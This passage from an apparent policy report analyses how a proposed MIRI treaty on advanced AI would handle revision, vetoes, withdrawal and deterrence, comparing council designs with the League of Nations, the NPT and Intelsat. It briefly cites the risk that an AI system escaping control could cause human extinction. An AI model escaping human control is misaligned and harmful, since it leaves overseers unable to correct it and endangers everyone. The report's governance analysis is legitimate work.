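Treaty timetables are slow by comparison. At METR's rate, the length of tasks would double ten times, or increase roughly a thousandfold, in the three years between MIRI's proposed review conferences. This shows what could happen among states that had not yet joined, but it is not a forecast, and a working halt would interrupt the trend. The change in IMF voting shares took five years to come into force, and even adjustments under the Montreal Protocol normally take about six months. But the American chip rule took effect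 four days after its release. Speed is one reason governments are likely to keep preferring controls they can impose alone.

### Who could block a change

MIRI's researchers dealt with part of this problem. The official in charge of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

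*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the MIRI text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a broader council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other parties would elect ten more. The two versions distribute power over revision in almost opposite ways:

| Decision | Version with a US–China council | Version with a 15-seat council |
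|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a threshold | The chief official, for 30 days | The same |
| Lasting change to a threshold | The United States or China can block it | A majority of the council can pass it |
| Proposing an amendment | Only the council; others can recommend | Any party, if a third of them support considering it |
| Adopting an amendment | The United States or China can block it | Any party can block it |
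| Review | A conference every three years | The same |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice and the loss of AI chips | The same |

Under the US–China version, a third country would have less of a voice than Bolivia had in the League's Assembly. It could send a recommendation, which the council would have to consider but could reject. The United States and China could rewrite every party's obligations without consulting the others. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that amendments "require substantial support from the parties", but their article requires only the council's consensus. The Allies similarly exaggerated the promise of revision when they described the Covenant to the Germans in June 1919.

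The council could admit new members only if both existing members agreed. China, for example, could keep India out even if India became a major AI power. Each new member would also gain a veto, which would give the founders a defensible reason to keep the council small.

The 15-seat version combines good and bad features of earlier treaties. A majority could tighten or loosen a threshold over American or Chinese objections, which goes further than any arms-control rule either country is likely to accept. Amendments would need unanimity, as advice under Article 19 probably did. One useful refinement is that an amendment recommended by the council would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days, so a government that wanted to block it would at least have to say so.

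Both versions heavily penalize withdrawal. A state that left would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or put them permanently out of use. It would also remain subject to "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. These barriers are intended to deter withdrawal because one state's exit might prompt others to race. But a threat to leave gives a member leverage only if leaving would hurt the others more than it would hurt that member, and for most countries these terms would remove that leverage completely. They would restrain the United States and China much less, because if either refused to give up its chips, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

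### Whether dissatisfied states would defect

The interwar record supports only a modest version of this claim. Most states with grievances against the peace treaties kept the peace, and almost all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have stayed in it even though it has no usable amendment procedure. Japan withdrew from naval limits even though it had the right to a conference on them.

Most governments could not meaningfully defect from an AI agreement, because only a few companies in a few countries make advanced chips, and a state that lost its supply could not easily replace it. A small dissatisfied state might refuse to join or quietly let foreigners run an unregistered data centre. Large-scale defection would most likely come from the two countries that MIRI would put in charge, and later perhaps from a third with its own chip industry.

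WAICO suggests a milder response, since its members have created another forum instead of breaking rules, much as the rising powers founded a development bank while waiting for votes at the IMF. None of them has defected from an AI security order, since they have never joined one. A Chinese company that rented American chips in Malaysia before the November rule broke no promise that China had made. The American government can punish evasion of its export controls, but it cannot appeal to *pacta sunt servanda*.

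The strongest reason to defect from an AI agreement might have little to do with its terms. A government that believed superhuman AI would give it lasting dominance could break any agreement, however generous its share of chips or votes. A revision clause would not satisfy it, just as a better procedure for moving frontiers would not have satisfied Hitler. The clause could still make other states less willing to help the defector.

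### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint that does not depend on treaty terms. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect that major powers may soon be able to deter one another's most destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for instance through cyberattacks. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and insist that they are analysing such a balance and not advocating attacks.

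Under deterrence, a rising power does not need a revision clause or have to persuade a council, because what a state can get away with changes as soon as its strength does. But deterrence has the same defect as *rebus sic stantibus*, which is that each government judges for itself. A government that wrongly decides a rival's project has become intolerable could start a war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but identifies serious limits. Deterrence might slow AI progress but is unlikely to stop it permanently, and it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. In bargaining terms, a state that expected its rival to reach that point soon would have a reason to attack first.

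MIRI's draft puts the same threat in a treaty. Parties could take Protective Actions against a dangerous project, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself. Article 15 of the Covenant avoided that mistake by leaving the parties to a dispute out of the unanimity requirement for Council reports.

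### The case against easy revision

MIRI's researchers deliberately made amendment difficult so that the agreement could withstand "short-term pressures to relax thresholds". Those pressures would be severe, because companies would lose a great deal of money and governments would constantly hear that a rival was about to cheat. Britain's naval agreement with Germany in 1935 shows how quickly a government can move from condemning a breach to accepting it as the new limit.

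An error might also be impossible to correct. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived the appearance of four more nuclear-armed states, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one failure with superhuman AI would be unacceptable, because a system that escaped control could cause human extinction. They report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Readers who think the risk is much lower will see less reason for such rigid terms, but a cautious rule is easy to defend at 10 per cent.

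The third objection comes from bargaining theory. Computing power, like the fortified ridge in the bargaining example, is a source of strength as well as something states want. A country that obtained a larger allowance might use it to become strong enough to demand more. Chips are easier to concede than a ridge because governments can transfer them a few thousand at a time, and small steps are less dangerous in James Fearon's model. But if AI systems took over AI research, even a modest increase in computing power could produce a sudden jump in capability.

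Some of this would be reversible. MIRI's researchers mention chips that would stop working unless several parties regularly renewed their licences, so the others could disable the chips of a state that broke the bargain. Czechoslovakia had no similar way to recover its fortifications. But switching off chips would not recover a model that a country had already trained and copied, so the safeguard would have to work before training finished.

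All three objections are mainly about loosening the limits, but a veto also blocks tightening them. As training methods improve, leaving the limits unchanged has the same effect as loosening them. The thirty-day emergency power would help only briefly, because either council member could let the stricter limit lapse. It would be safer to make tightening easy and loosening hard than to require consensus for both.

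### Separate rules for limits, votes and benefits

States outside the leading group are asking mainly for access and a say in decisions, and a treaty could grant both without raising the limit on dangerous training. It could have a strict rule for changing safety limits and a more flexible one for changing votes, fees and shares of permitted computing power. The Treaty of Versailles similarly gave reparations their own review procedure and left frontiers to Article 19.

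Some existing organisations combine different voting rules. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes ITER, the international fusion project. There, the European Union has 45 per cent of the vote and each other member has about 10 per cent, but many issues require unanimity. The overview also mentions the International Seabed Authority, which lacked weighted voting and failed to bring in the United States. Equal votes may please rising powers but keep out the state whose participation matters most.

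The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it gave up some control to create an international one, Intelsat, in 1964. Its company, Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the votes under an interim agreement. The permanent terms, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped any single member's vote at 40 per cent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* prefers Intelsat as the model for a joint project to build human-level AI, and recommends that such a project avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Applying Intelsat's voting formula to an order that restricts AI is this report's inference. The formula would let a rising power gain votes without proving that the old terms were unjust, provided that no national legislature had to approve each update, as the American Congress had to approve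 changes at the IMF.

The separation would not be complete, because a country that cannot train new models can still run many copies of old ones for military work or research. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could cause catastrophic harm in use, or automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. On METR's figures, that point may not be far off. A larger share of permitted computing power would then make a country more powerful, and all the objections to concessions would return.

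Technology might also make promises easier to trust. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that AI agents that obey the treaties their governments have signed could make otherwise unattainable agreements possible. A status quo power might concede more to a rival whose systems could not break the agreement. The legal and technical obstacles are considerable, and it is unclear how anyone would verify that a rival's military did not also have agents that could break treaties. If the method worked, governments could no longer quietly ignore an obsolete clause, so they would need a lawful way to change it.

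Smaller states would have the most influence over revision rules before they joined. MIRI's suggested sequence starts with measures between the United States and China and brings in other countries later, when most of the terms would already exist. But a few smaller countries control supplies that both powers need. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that states with such leverage might join the council. Such a state could ask for a vote on future terms in return for its cooperation. It would be unwise to accept a promise of later review instead, since the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost most of their bargaining power once they had made that treaty permanent.
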